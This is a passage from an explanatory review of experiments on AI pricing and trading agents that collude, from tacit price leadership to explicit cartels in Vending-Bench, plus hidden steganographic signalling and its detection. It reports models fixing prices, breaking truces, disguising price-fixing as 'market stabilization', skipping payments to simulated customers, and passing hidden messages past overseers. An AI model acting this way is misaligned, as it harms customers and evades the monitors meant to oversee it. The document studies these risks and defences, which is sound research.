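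In some markets, prices settled too high to maximize the firms' profits, most clearly in the four Gemini markets mentioned earlier, which Lee reports as stuck at 3.00. (Lee also counts 18 of the 20 Gemini markets as clearly more profitable than competition, which a market at 3.00 cannot be, so some of the four probably settled at a somewhat lower price.) The agents saw no reason to deviate, but according to the demand formula, a firm that cut its price from 3.00 to 2.90 while the others kept theirs at 3.00 would have earned 40% more. Cutting its price to 1.79 would have raised its earnings per period from 0.034 to 0.54.

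The GPT firms reached a similar outcome in a different way. In 14 of their 20 same-model markets, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in two they fell below cost. The firms' notes contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay near rivals' prices and adjust when the gap grew too large. If every firm follows such a rule, prices in the market depend on whichever firm last changed its price.

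Two GPT firms out of four were enough to keep most markets from settling. Only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. These high prices are mistakes, not successful collusion, but they still hurt customers. On average, customers in the all-Gemini and all-GPT markets were worse off than they would have been under a monopoly.

### Who collects the profit

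In the markets with two models, DeepSeek firms earned more than Claude or Gemini firms, Claude firms earned more than Gemini firms, and all three earned more than GPT firms. Lee writes that the same order appeared when all four competed, but the reported index there is slightly higher for Claude (0.16) than for DeepSeek (0.12).

Gemini, the model that raised prices the most, earned the least of the three models that can keep a price steady. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. The six-cent difference won the DeepSeek firms many more customers, and they earned about 0.186 per period, compared with 0.152 for the Gemini firms. The DeepSeek firms' collusion index was also much higher in this market, at 0.87, than when they competed only with each other, at 0.24.

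Lee attributes the order to price leadership, citing a 1983 model in which a group of leaders sets the price and the remaining firms take it as given. The followers earn more than the leaders because they do not have to hold back sales. GPT firms lost instead because of bad timing. They tended to be too expensive just after a partner had cut its price and too cheap just after the partner had raised it.

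One firm can lead and the other profit even when both use the same model. Bichler and colleagues ran two agents on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each with different software around it. One agent read the full price history and posted a price. The other returned probabilities based on a summary, as the lower-cost agents described earlier did, but its system called the model in every period. The products were identical, so the seller with the lower price won every customer.

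When both agents could see each other's prices, the first agent charged the maximum of 0.36 throughout the last 100 periods. The second matched it two thirds of the time and priced one step lower the rest of the time, which gave it 66% of the profit. Together they earned 98% of the monopoly profit. When the second agent could not see its rival's price, it still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. The average market price fell to 0.26, still well above the competitive level, and the second agent took 71% of the profit.

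These are single runs, and which agent earns more can change. In another market, one agent had the full history and the other read a summary, and both posted one price per period. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent that read the summary took 86% of the profit. When Bichler and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with medium reasoning instead, the agent with the full history took 96%.

### Why one paper calls collusion fragile and the other does not

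Keppo and colleagues mostly changed what an agent wanted or could see, which weakens its reason to keep prices high or its ability to notice undercutting. Lee kept these the same and changed the model. Both studies tested mixing different models, and they roughly agree that it does not lower prices much, although Keppo and colleagues specifically mixed a large model with a small one. Lee also cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as same-model pairs.

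The two papers also use different baselines. Keppo and colleagues compare the patient and short-sighted pair with two patient agents, so the lift falls from 22% to 10%. Lee compares each mix with the average of its same-model markets. By that standard, the pair's 10% lift is about what would be expected, because the average of 22% for two patient agents and 0% for two short-sighted ones is 11%. Keppo and colleagues' baseline shows the effect of replacing a collusive firm with a competitive one, while Lee's shows whether mixing has an effect beyond how collusive each participant is.

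Finally, Keppo and colleagues measure price, while Lee mainly measures profit. In all seven of Lee's mixed markets, the average price was lower than expected from the same-model markets. For Gemini with Claude, the difference was only two cents. The collusion index rose in that market because Gemini on its own charged more than the monopoly price and Claude charged less, while together they charged close to it. Customers there did about as well as they did on average in the two same-model markets. Lee did not test these price differences for significance, and the largest were in markets with GPT, which overcharged heavily on its own. Still, "mixing does not reduce collusion" describes the firms' profits better than the prices customers paid.

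All these markets kept the same participants from start to finish. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) replaced one of two colluding agents partway through a run, though in a different task. The agents checked each other's code and colluded by approving work without the evidence that the rules required. While the reward for correct verdicts continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, even though the newcomer ran a different model. Without the reward, newcomers running the same model never joined in. Cahyono also tried a pricing market but could not use it because new agents did not price competitively at the start. That leaves open whether changing one seller's model partway through a run would lower prices.

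### Undercuts that go unanswered

Price leadership does not require firms to punish an undercut, and the agents in Lee's markets rarely did so once prices had settled. Lee counted how often a firm cut its price in the period after a rival first moved at least a cent below it.

| Model | Periods 2–30 | Periods 31–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 51% | 22% |
| Claude | 54% | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 31% |
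| GPT | 23% | 30% |

The DeepSeek firms that priced six cents below Gemini earned more than their rivals, and Lee found that such gaps persisted. If threats were holding prices up, undercutting should have been unprofitable. In the market of Bichler and colleagues where both agents saw all prices, the undercutting agent took every customer in a third of the last 100 periods, and its rival kept charging the maximum. Fish and colleagues interpret their own results as fear of retaliation combined with actual retaliation when prices fall. The newer experiments give little evidence of actual retaliation, at least against small undercuts in settled markets.

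Price leadership alone does not explain these prices either, because a follower that chose its best reply would have set a much lower price. In the market that Gemini and DeepSeek shared, a DeepSeek firm could have earned about 30% more for one period by cutting its price to 1.51. In a Claude market at the average price of 1.91, the best undercut would have raised a firm's profit for one period by about 50%.

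The DeepSeek firms may have avoided undercutting because they expected a price war. More than half of the undercuts that DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude firms faced in the first 30 periods did lead to a price cut, and 53% of DeepSeek's notes mention price wars. That explanation fits Claude less well, since only 4% of its notes mention price wars and its markets were the most profitable of the four same-model groups. Claude firms may have stopped looking for better prices. In two fifths of cases, they never changed their price after period 30. An agent that keeps its price fixed does not punish its rivals, but it also never finds out that undercutting would be profitable. Critics suspected the same weakness in Q-learning programs.

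Many of the late undercuts were probably too small to be worth responding to. After 48% of them, a Gemini firm's price was within two cents of its rival's, even though Gemini firms had cut their prices in only 22% of cases. Neither Lee nor Keppo and colleagues forced an agent to make a large cut, and Fish and colleagues didn't either, so fear of a price war may still be keeping prices high.

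## Experiments in which the agents can exchange messages

The pricing agents in the markets above could not message their rivals. Agents that can do so do not need to guess which price the others are aiming for. Reece (2026) quoted a TechCrunch account of a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run small businesses. Three agents, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, ran competing vending machines and bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

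The message settled which price to charge but did not remove the incentive to undercut it. By undercutting, Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance to win every customer who compared prices.

An agreed price floor makes cheating easier to recognise, since a firm that charges $2.14 when the floor is $2.15 can't have simply misunderstood. But talking can weaken the threat of a price war. A firm that has just cheated can propose going back to the high price, and its rivals may earn more by accepting than by punishing it.

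### A price floor within three rounds

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete by posting prices. The three to eight agents in each game had the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private back-channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. In round 1, one agent had already proposed fixing prices and dividing the market. It wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches.

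Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weak evidence of it, because sellers with the same costs and similar products would also charge the same price if competition had driven prices down to cost. Anthropic does not report the price levels, the number of runs or the models used in this game. The experiment therefore shows that agents with separate goals can form an open cartel quickly, but not how often they do so or how much it costs customers.

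Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) distinguish three routes by which agents can come to act together: open negotiation, following a partner's lead, and silent parallel choice. Anthropic's agents negotiated openly when they had the back-channel. Without it, they may have followed whichever agent moved first, or each may have picked the same price independently. A record of when each agent changed its price would help distinguish these two explanations. The agents in Shi, Zhang and Yang's experiments share a reward, so none of them can gain by cheating the others, and the experiments can't show which route competing firms' agents would take.

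Anthropic attributes the pricing result to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to do the same thing, which can eliminate normal competition. But similarity can also destroy cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both do better if they both cooperate, Anthropic's agents all defected at the same time even though they could communicate, which ruined their rewards.

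A channel also has legitimate uses. When Anthropic had agents share a computer system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. As a possible solution, Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules. Competing sellers could use the same kind of forum to fix prices.

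### Sellers who chat in an auction

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) measured how a message channel affects prices by running the same market for ten sessions with the channel and ten without it. Five buyers and five sellers, all language-model agents for different companies, traded lots of an unnamed heavy metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer. In every round, each seller could post an asking price, each buyer could post a bid, and each agent could trade at most one lot. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

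All the agents in this comparison ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and each had the goal of earning as much as possible for its own company by the end of the last round. When the message channel was on, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt did not suggest using the channel to collude, but Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to take its mere presence as a hint to do so.

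Sellers who could chat kept their average asking price above $90, and their asking prices grew more similar as the session went on. Without chat, sellers stopped asking for more than $90 after the first ten rounds. Agrawal and colleagues also had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each seller's private reasoning and rate how strongly it was aimed at coordination. The ratings were significantly higher when sellers could chat. The model's ratings barely changed when it read the same text ten times, but this consistency doesn't show that they were accurate.

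The effect on the prices buyers paid is less certain. The average trade price was $90.52 with chat and $87.71 without, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap ($88.06 to $92.87 and $86.18 to $89.69). The sellers' total profit was lower with chat, at $451 compared with $613, but those intervals also overlap.

The number of trades explains how a higher price could go with a lower profit. Dividing total profit by the average margin over cost gives roughly 43 completed trades out of a possible 150 for sellers who chatted, and 79 for sellers who didn't. Sellers who chatted held out for prices that buyers often refused, and each missed trade wasted the $20 by which the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost. By the same rough calculation, buyers gained about $980 in total without chat and $410 with it, and missed trades accounted for most of the difference.

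Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between cost and value, as the competitive price. But with five buyers who would pay up to $100 and five sellers who would accept as little as $80, all ten could trade at any price in between, so supply and demand alone don't determine a single competitive price. A price of $91 could come from hard bargaining by sellers who had no agreement with each other. The falling number of trades and the increasingly similar asks are better signs of coordination than the price level.

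Agrawal and colleagues also varied the sellers' models, with a chat channel available throughout. Five GPT-4.1 sellers got an average of $91.44 per lot, five sellers on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got $88.63, and a group of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers got $89.37. All three intervals overlap. GPT-4.1 sellers earned $603 in these sessions, in which some of the buyers ran on Claude, and $451 in the earlier set with the same chat channel. That difference is nearly as large as the difference between sessions with and without the channel, so ten sessions are too few to say much about profits.

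### A threat from the boss and a regulator reading along

In further sessions, Agrawal and colleagues added a message from the company's chief executive to the sellers' prompts. The message warned that management was tracking the average price of each agent's closed trades and would decommission any agent that failed to maintain healthy margins. In other sessions, an overseer agent read the sellers' messages and rated them for collusion. Sellers were told that they could lose their trading licence. After the overseer gave the highest rating, the system limited every seller's messages to five characters for the rest of the session.

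| Conditions for the sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Trades, estimated from profit (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Chat | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Chat and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Chat and message from the boss | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Chat, overseer and message from the boss | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The chief executive's message raised the price far more than chat did, and here the confidence intervals are far apart. But the message rewarded a high price per trade, which gave even a seller acting alone a reason to hold out. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that sellers may simply have become more reluctant to lower their prices. Holding out was also easy. The researchers had set the opening asks at random between $95 and $100, so to end up at $96, sellers only had to wait for buyers to raise their bids.

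Some sellers coordinated explicitly. In round 10 of one session, before anyone had traded, a seller called on the others to "remain disciplined above $96.57" and reminded them that the CEO cared about average prices. Total profit was no higher with a message from the CEO than with chat alone.

With the overseer and no message from the boss, prices were lower than with chat alone, and the intervals do not overlap. But the overseer both threatened sellers' licences and cut their messages short. Some sellers still sent a single character, such as a downward arrow, that others could read as a signal. When the boss's message was also in the prompt, the overseer barely changed the price. The agents apparently gave more weight to the threat of being decommissioned than to losing the licence, even though a company without a licence can't sell anything.

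### Who proposes a cartel in Vending-Bench

Agrawal and colleagues tested models that are now old. Andon Labs has repeatedly tested newer ones in Vending-Bench, a long simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate purchase prices and work out what customers will pay. In the Arena version, as AI Engineer (2026) describes it, competing agents each have their own machine and can undercut one another or negotiate deals. They communicate by email.

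Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there while competing against machines run by Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. According to the business magazine Inc., it wrote to one rival that it was already coordinating with another to avoid a race to the bottom, and asked the rival to charge the same prices, $2.50 for snacks and soda and $3.00 for water. Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6 this AI just passed the vending machine test* recounts that the price of water rose to $3 and that the agent congratulated itself that its "pricing coordination worked".

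Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview formed similar cartels. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the lab found that Opus 4.8 still divided markets and fixed prices, but fixed prices less often than its predecessors.

The trend then reversed. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable proposed every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5 never did. A cartel needs one agent to propose it and another to accept, so how often cartels form depends on the rivals as well as on the model being tested.

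Fable proposed cartels but ended with less money than both rivals, including the one that had refused to join. Agents in Vending-Bench make many decisions besides pricing, so this result cannot be attributed to pricing alone. Still, it fits the pattern from markets without messages, where the firm that keeps its prices high often earns less than its rivals.

Because five runs are few, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations that it uses internally. Fable formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. News reports usually repeat these figures, which do not come from Vending-Bench itself. The difference between the models is not conclusive, because a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear in about one in ten such comparisons even if the two models were equally prone to form cartels.

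Part of the gap may come from how many emails the models send. Fable sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. But the share of its emails that were used to coordinate was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

The agents also broke their agreements. In the runs with Opus 5, Sol and Kimi K3, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the American law against cartels, but later proposed splitting up products or setting price floors anyway. Customers benefit from a broken truce only while it stays broken, and the number of cartels or truces in a run does not show how long prices stayed high.

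### A real marketplace for used goods

Agents have also traded real goods on behalf of different people. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 of the company's employees each received a $100 budget and a Claude agent. In December 2025, Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted listings and haggled in an office messaging channel without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods in person.

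Anthropic did not look for collusion, and its market gave sellers little opportunity to collude. Cola sellers can agree on a price with each other, but someone selling a used snowboard or 19 ping-pong balls may have no direct competitor. Anthropic also says it did not make the marketplace especially competitive. The absence of reported cartels is therefore not evidence that agents behave better when the goods are real.

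Project Deal shows that principals may not notice when their agents bargain badly. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two runs it randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Over all four runs, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and bought it for $2.45 less, at an average price of about $20. Yet participants rated the fairness of their deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 was neutral. People who cannot tell that their own agent bargained badly are also unlikely to notice when sellers' agents have agreed on a price beforehand.

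Instructions mattered less than which model the agent ran on. Agents whose owners had told them to bargain aggressively did not sell significantly more items, and they got no better prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. In the pricing experiments of Fish and colleagues, by contrast, one sentence in the prompt changed prices a great deal. The two settings differ in many ways, so the contrast may not mean much, but it is a reason not to assume that every change of wording will affect a real market.

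### Are the agents playing a part?

A simulated vending business with emails from rivals resembles a story, and language models are trained on many stories about ruthless traders. The prompts encourage models to treat the simulation as such a story. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Mythos Preview, quotes an Arena prompt that threatens underperforming agents with shutdown. Radio Royal says that Opus 4.6 had instructions to do whatever it took. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, sellers faced a threat similar to the Arena prompt's in the sessions with the highest prices. Robinson and Burden's experiment, described earlier, also suggests that such framing affects whether models cooperate.

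The agents sometimes write that they know they are in a simulation. Fable reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs believes this awareness is often the reason for the model's excuses. If so, cartel rates in Vending-Bench may overstate how often the same model would collude when dealing with real customers.

Other evidence fits less well with the idea that Fable treated the simulation as permission for everything. Fable refused when Andon Labs tried to get it to commit insurance fraud. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". An agent that thought everything was permitted would have had no reason to refuse fraud or to look for a way to disguise price-fixing. Andon Labs speculates that Fable's limits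 depend on how easily others could detect an act, not on how much harm it would do. Alternatively, its training may have covered fraud more thoroughly than cartels.

The fictional setting also can't explain why GPT-5.5 refused every invitation in the runs where Opus 4.8 accepted some, since both models were running vending machines in the same market. GPT-5.5 may have been less aware that the market was simulated, or it may have been following a firmer rule against price-fixing.

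Agents may also role-play in real transactions. In Project Deal, an employee had given one agent real goods and a real budget, and the agent apologised for a late reply by saying that it had been busy "moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a human who was chatting online.

Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* cites Andon's co-founder, who says this differs from a person playing a video game because it is less clear that models reliably tell a simulation from reality in a way that limits what they do. An experimenter could test this by giving agents the same market and channel, telling some that the customers are simulated and others that they are real, and comparing how often they propose a cartel. If a shop gives its agent a prompt like the one in Arena and the agent plays the ruthless trader, customers pay the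 cartel price whatever the agent's reasons.

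## Hidden signals in prices and text

The cartels in Vending-Bench were easy to find because the agents proposed them in plain English. If an agent hid its proposal in an ordinary-looking message, or in a price, someone who read everything might still miss it. This possibility raises three separate questions: whether language models can hide messages, whether they do so when instructed, and whether agents that serve rival firms would do so without instruction. An experiment that instructs a model to hide a message provides evidence only on the first two.

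In two cases from the 1990s, the US government alleged that firms run by people had signalled to each other through market data on their own initiative. The cases also help explain what makes such a signal readable.

### Bids that ended in a market's number

Between August 1996 and January 1997, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, auctioned 1,479 licences for mobile-phone spectrum, three in each of 493 local markets. Bidding stayed open on all the licences until a round passed with no new bid on any of them. After each round, the FCC published who had bid how much for which licence.

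The Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp* (1998) alleges that Omnipoint, one of the bidders, used the last three digits of some bids to tell rivals which market it wanted. The FCC had numbered every market, and Toledo, Ohio, was 444. The table lists the last bids that Omnipoint and its rival NextWave made for three licences. Before these bids, NextWave was leading in Lancaster and Toledo, and Omnipoint was leading in Salisbury.

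| Round | Licence (market number) | Bidder | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | Salisbury (398) | NextWave | $51,000 |
| 168 | Toledo (444) | Omnipoint | $1,251,015 |
| 169 | Toledo (444) | NextWave | $1,377,001 |
| 170 | Toledo (444) | Omnipoint | $1,515,002 |
| 170 | Lancaster (240) | Omnipoint | $513,444, withdrawn |
| 170 | Salisbury (398) | Omnipoint | $67,444, withdrawn |
| 171 | Lancaster (240) | Omnipoint | $512,444 |
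| 171 | Lancaster (240) | NextWave | $514,000 |
| 171 | Salisbury (398) | Omnipoint | $66,444 |
| 171 | Salisbury (398) | NextWave | $68,000 |

In the government's interpretation, Omnipoint was offering to stop bidding for Lancaster and Salisbury if NextWave gave up Toledo. NextWave took back the two smaller licences and stopped bidding for Toledo, although it was willing to pay more than Omnipoint's last bid. Omnipoint then stopped bidding for Lancaster and Salisbury.

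Without the digits, the bids would have been ambiguous. The Department of Justice points out that a company might bid for a licence because it wants it, because it looks cheap, or because the auction rules require it to stay active. The code removed most of that doubt at almost no cost, since $444 is less than 0.1% of the Lancaster bid. NextWave could read the code without any earlier agreement because both companies had the same list of market numbers and saw the same published bids, all of which investigators later had too.

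Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz, economists who had advised the government on the case, searched the whole auction for such signals. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) reports that only 6 of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, through coded bids or through retaliation whose meaning was clear without a code. Those six won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On two of the three blocks of licences, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34.

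It is harder to say how much of that difference the signals caused. Prices were not noticeably lower on the licences that bidders won after signalling. Cramton and Schwartz think this comparison understates the effect, because companies probably signalled where competition was fiercest, and the threat of retaliation could have lowered prices on other licences too. They also caution that their evidence is circumstantial and that some apparent signals may be coincidences. Omnipoint settled without a trial or any admission. The FCC later restricted bidders to a short list of preset bid increments, which left much less room for codes.

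### Fares that nobody could buy yet

Airlines had more to negotiate because they competed on thousands of routes and their costs differed by route. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992), eight US airlines negotiated fares between 1988 and 1990 through the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, a firm they owned that collected and distributed fare data.

An airline could file a fare with a first ticket date, the future day when it would go on sale. The airline could postpone or withdraw the fare before then, so it could propose an increase without losing passengers. In the alleged scheme, one airline filed higher fares with a first ticket date two weeks away. Its rivals responded by filing the same fares, different fares or fares on other routes. The airlines kept postponing the date until all the important competitors had filed the same increase for the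 same day, and only then withdrew the cheaper tickets.

An airline could try to end a rival's discount by putting a cheap fare on one of the rival's profitable routes, set to expire in a few days. Footnote codes linked this fare to the rival's discount. The rival could agree to end both fares by giving its discount the same expiry date.

Customers saw little of this. The airlines had computer programs that sorted every fare change each day and revealed links between routes. Travel agents could look up only one route at a time, and their systems did not show the footnote codes. The Department of Justice called the exchange "essentially private", although all the data passed through a central database and so left a record.

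The Department of Justice's 1994 settlement in *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* addressed this difference in what rivals and customers could see. It barred the airlines from publishing first ticket dates and from using duplicate or empty footnotes. The publishing company could no longer show airlines a fare change before it reached the travel agents' systems. An airline could still announce a sale's end date if it advertised the sale to the public. The airlines admitted no wrongdoing in this case either.

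### What language models could do in 2024

In the airline and spectrum cases, the signals were in market data. Language models also produce long texts, which leave much more room to hide signals. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines secret collusion as collusion in which agents communicate through hidden channels that look innocuous.

They argue that an agent may have an incentive to collude secretly even if nobody made it want to deceive. Suppose that colluding adds 10 to an agent's score and getting caught subtracts 20. The agent scores 0 if it behaves honestly, −10 if it colludes openly, and 10 if it colludes without getting caught. Training that rewards only the score would therefore favour hidden collusion. The argument assumes that hiding always works. If the chance of getting caught is $d$, secret collusion scores $10-20d$ on average,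 so a monitor that catches it more than half the time removes the incentive.

Motwani and colleagues tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which are now old, and measured the separate skills that hidden communication requires. One skill was choosing the same code as another copy of the model without discussing it. Copies of GPT-4 agreed on a simple code about 56% of the time and on a complex one about 16% of the time. When an overseer was also reading the messages, GPT-4 agents coordinated without the overseer noticing in about 26% of attempts. Larger models generally did better, but none could do advanced steganography, and Motwani and colleagues thought that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk at the time.

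One case study came closer to uninstructed use of hidden signals. A GPT-4 agent had confidential company information and several instructions not to share it, and it had been told that an overseer was watching. It first refused to advise a user based on this information. But when the researchers supplied background knowledge that the agent and the user shared and the overseer apparently lacked, the agent passed the information on in disguise. Nobody had told it to break the rule, but it relied on knowledge the researchers had supplied, and the recipient was a user, not a rival firm's agent.

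Motwani and colleagues also describe early experiments in which models learned codes through training that rewarded successful communication. These experiments show how training pressure could produce the skill, but the researchers chose to reward communication, whereas for collusion to emerge, the agents would have to choose to communicate this way themselves. A monitor could defend against such codes by paraphrasing each message before passing it on. Motwani and colleagues prove that this limits how much information an agent can hide but does not reduce it to zero.

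### Newer models that follow an instruction to hide a message

Models from 2026 vary widely in how well they hide and read messages. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash an everyday writing task, a short secret and a rule for hiding it. The models wrote 7,200 texts under six rules, then tried to recover the secrets from their own texts.

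Researchers usually count how often the reader recovers the secret. Tailor and colleagues show that both successes and failures can be misleading. In 168 texts, the secret was there but the reader missed it, so a failed exchange does not mean that the writer hid nothing. To test the successes, they changed the hidden message in 58 texts by a single character. Gemini still returned the original message in 44 cases and the altered one in only 4. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini read the new one in 48 of 49 cases. Gemini was evidently reading the texts, but it may have corrected the single-character changes because they looked like typing errors.

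The largest difference between models appeared when all three read the same 158 texts. Gemini recovered 157 of the secrets, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku one. Gemini had written 153 of those texts itself, so the comparison partly measures how well a model decodes its own writing. All three are small, fast models, and their developers' flagship models might do better.

On another set of 72 texts, all written by Gemini, Claude Haiku found only 5 secrets. After the researchers explained how to extract them, it found 57. GPT-5.4-mini improved only from 16 to 30. Claude Haiku had failed mostly because it didn't know where to look. That matters for competing firms because their agents would have nobody to explain the code to them.

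### Reaching the same code without meeting

Two agents deployed by different firms must choose the same code, down to the details, before either can read the other's hidden messages. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) finds that agents acting separately often settle on the same broad type of code but seldom on every detail, so agreeing on a code is now a bigger barrier than having the skill to use one.

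Omnipoint avoided this barrier by using a public list that its rival already had. But a code that a stranger can guess is also easier for an investigator to guess. Two copies of one language model might settle on the same code, just as they might settle on the same focal price. If the model is commercially available, though, an investigator can run a copy too.

Hidden messages between agents of rival firms could still emerge. Fable 5's phrase "market stabilization" and the arrows that sellers sent in Agrawal and colleagues' auction come close to secret codes, but the phrase was an easily recognized euphemism, and the overseer could read the arrows.

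An experimenter could look for a working hidden channel by adapting Tailor and colleagues' editing test. Pricing agents for different firms would exchange ordinary business messages, with no instruction to hide anything. The experimenter would then reword some messages without changing their ordinary meaning. If the recipients' prices differed consistently from those in runs with the original wording, something other than the ordinary meaning had influenced the prices. The experimenter would still need to rule out that the agents were reacting to a change in tone.

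A hidden channel would add little in the standard test market, because identical sellers there already reach high prices by watching each other's prices. It would help more where firms have to trade concessions, as the airlines did, or decide in advance who wins which contract.

### Looking for hidden coordination from outside

A marketplace operator cannot inspect the models that competing firms use, so it cannot use activation probes or any other method that needs a model's internals. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for this situation. Steganalysis means looking for statistical traces of a hidden message without having to decode it.

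For example, on a platform where suppliers' agents bid for contracts, the detector observes what the agents write, when they act, and which tools they call, such as a search of past bids. It compares their wording with ordinary text from the same setting and looks for unusual patterns in timing and tool use. Across many repeated auctions, it also measures mutual information, or how much an agent's output reveals about who will win. Finally, it shuffles the agents' identities in the records. If the agents are interchangeable and not coordinating, the shuffled records should look much like the real ones.

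A statistical model combines these measures into one score. Ghanem sets the alarm threshold by scoring control episodes in which nobody has a reason to collude. With a false-alarm budget of 1%, the threshold is the score that only 1% of these episodes exceed. A stricter budget allows 0.1%.

A detector's false-alarm rate matters a great deal if collusion is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 groups of agents collude and that a detector catches half of them. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags 99 innocent groups, so only about a third of its 149 alarms are correct. If it still catches half of the colluding groups at a 0.1% rate, it flags about ten innocent groups, and about five in six alarms are correct.

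Ghanem states that all the performance figures in the August 2026 manuscript are illustrative placeholders to be replaced with measurements, so it is still unknown whether the detector can catch half. The manuscript presents a design and a planned experiment in which the colluding agents keep revising their code in response to the detector.

It also contains a theoretical limit that applies to any detector with the same access:

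$$\text{detection rate} \;\le\; \alpha + \delta$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, measures how different the visible records of colluding and honest agents are. If $\alpha$ is 1% and $\delta$ is 0.05, no detector can catch more than 6% of the colluders, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that agents are not colluding. An operator that sees only part of the records generally has a smaller $\delta$.

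Real markets would also make the control episodes hard to choose. A supplier with low costs wins more often in honest competition, so its identity matters even without collusion. The controls would have to include similar differences between firms. An operator that takes its controls from past auctions may not know whether those were honest. If some were collusive, the threshold will be too high and the detector will miss similar collusion later.

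Ghanem acknowledges that agents can also coordinate without hiding a message. Tacit collusion, for example, leaves no message to decode. The sellers' prices may still move together closely enough to raise an alarm, but honest sellers' prices may do the same when their costs rise at the same time.

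## Detecting collusion from prices and profits

An investigator with no messages to read has to look for collusion in market data. Anyone can see sellers' posted prices. A marketplace such as Amazon also records how much each seller sells, but often only the sellers know what their goods cost them. The tests an authority or platform can run depend largely on which of these data it has.

### Comparing prices with a competitive benchmark

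The simplest test compares prices with what competing firms would charge. An experimenter knows demand and costs, but an authority would have to estimate them, and a small mistake can change the result. In the standard test market, a price of 1.47 is competitive for two firms, but by the figures in *Market Signal Injection* (2026) it is 7.5% above the competitive level for three.

Even when the competitive benchmark is correct, prices may exceed it because sellers misjudge demand. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) is about sellers who fit the wrong demand formula to their data and then charge the price that looks best under it. Their prices can end up above the competitive level without any intent to cooperate.

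Bichler and colleagues found a related pattern when they let seven conventional learning programs compete in pairs. The products were identical, so competition should have pushed prices down almost to cost, and in most pairings it did. But when two copies of a program called UCB competed, their prices were 93% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price after ten million periods. UCB favours prices whose profit is still uncertain, and it learns only from its own profit, without using its rival's price.

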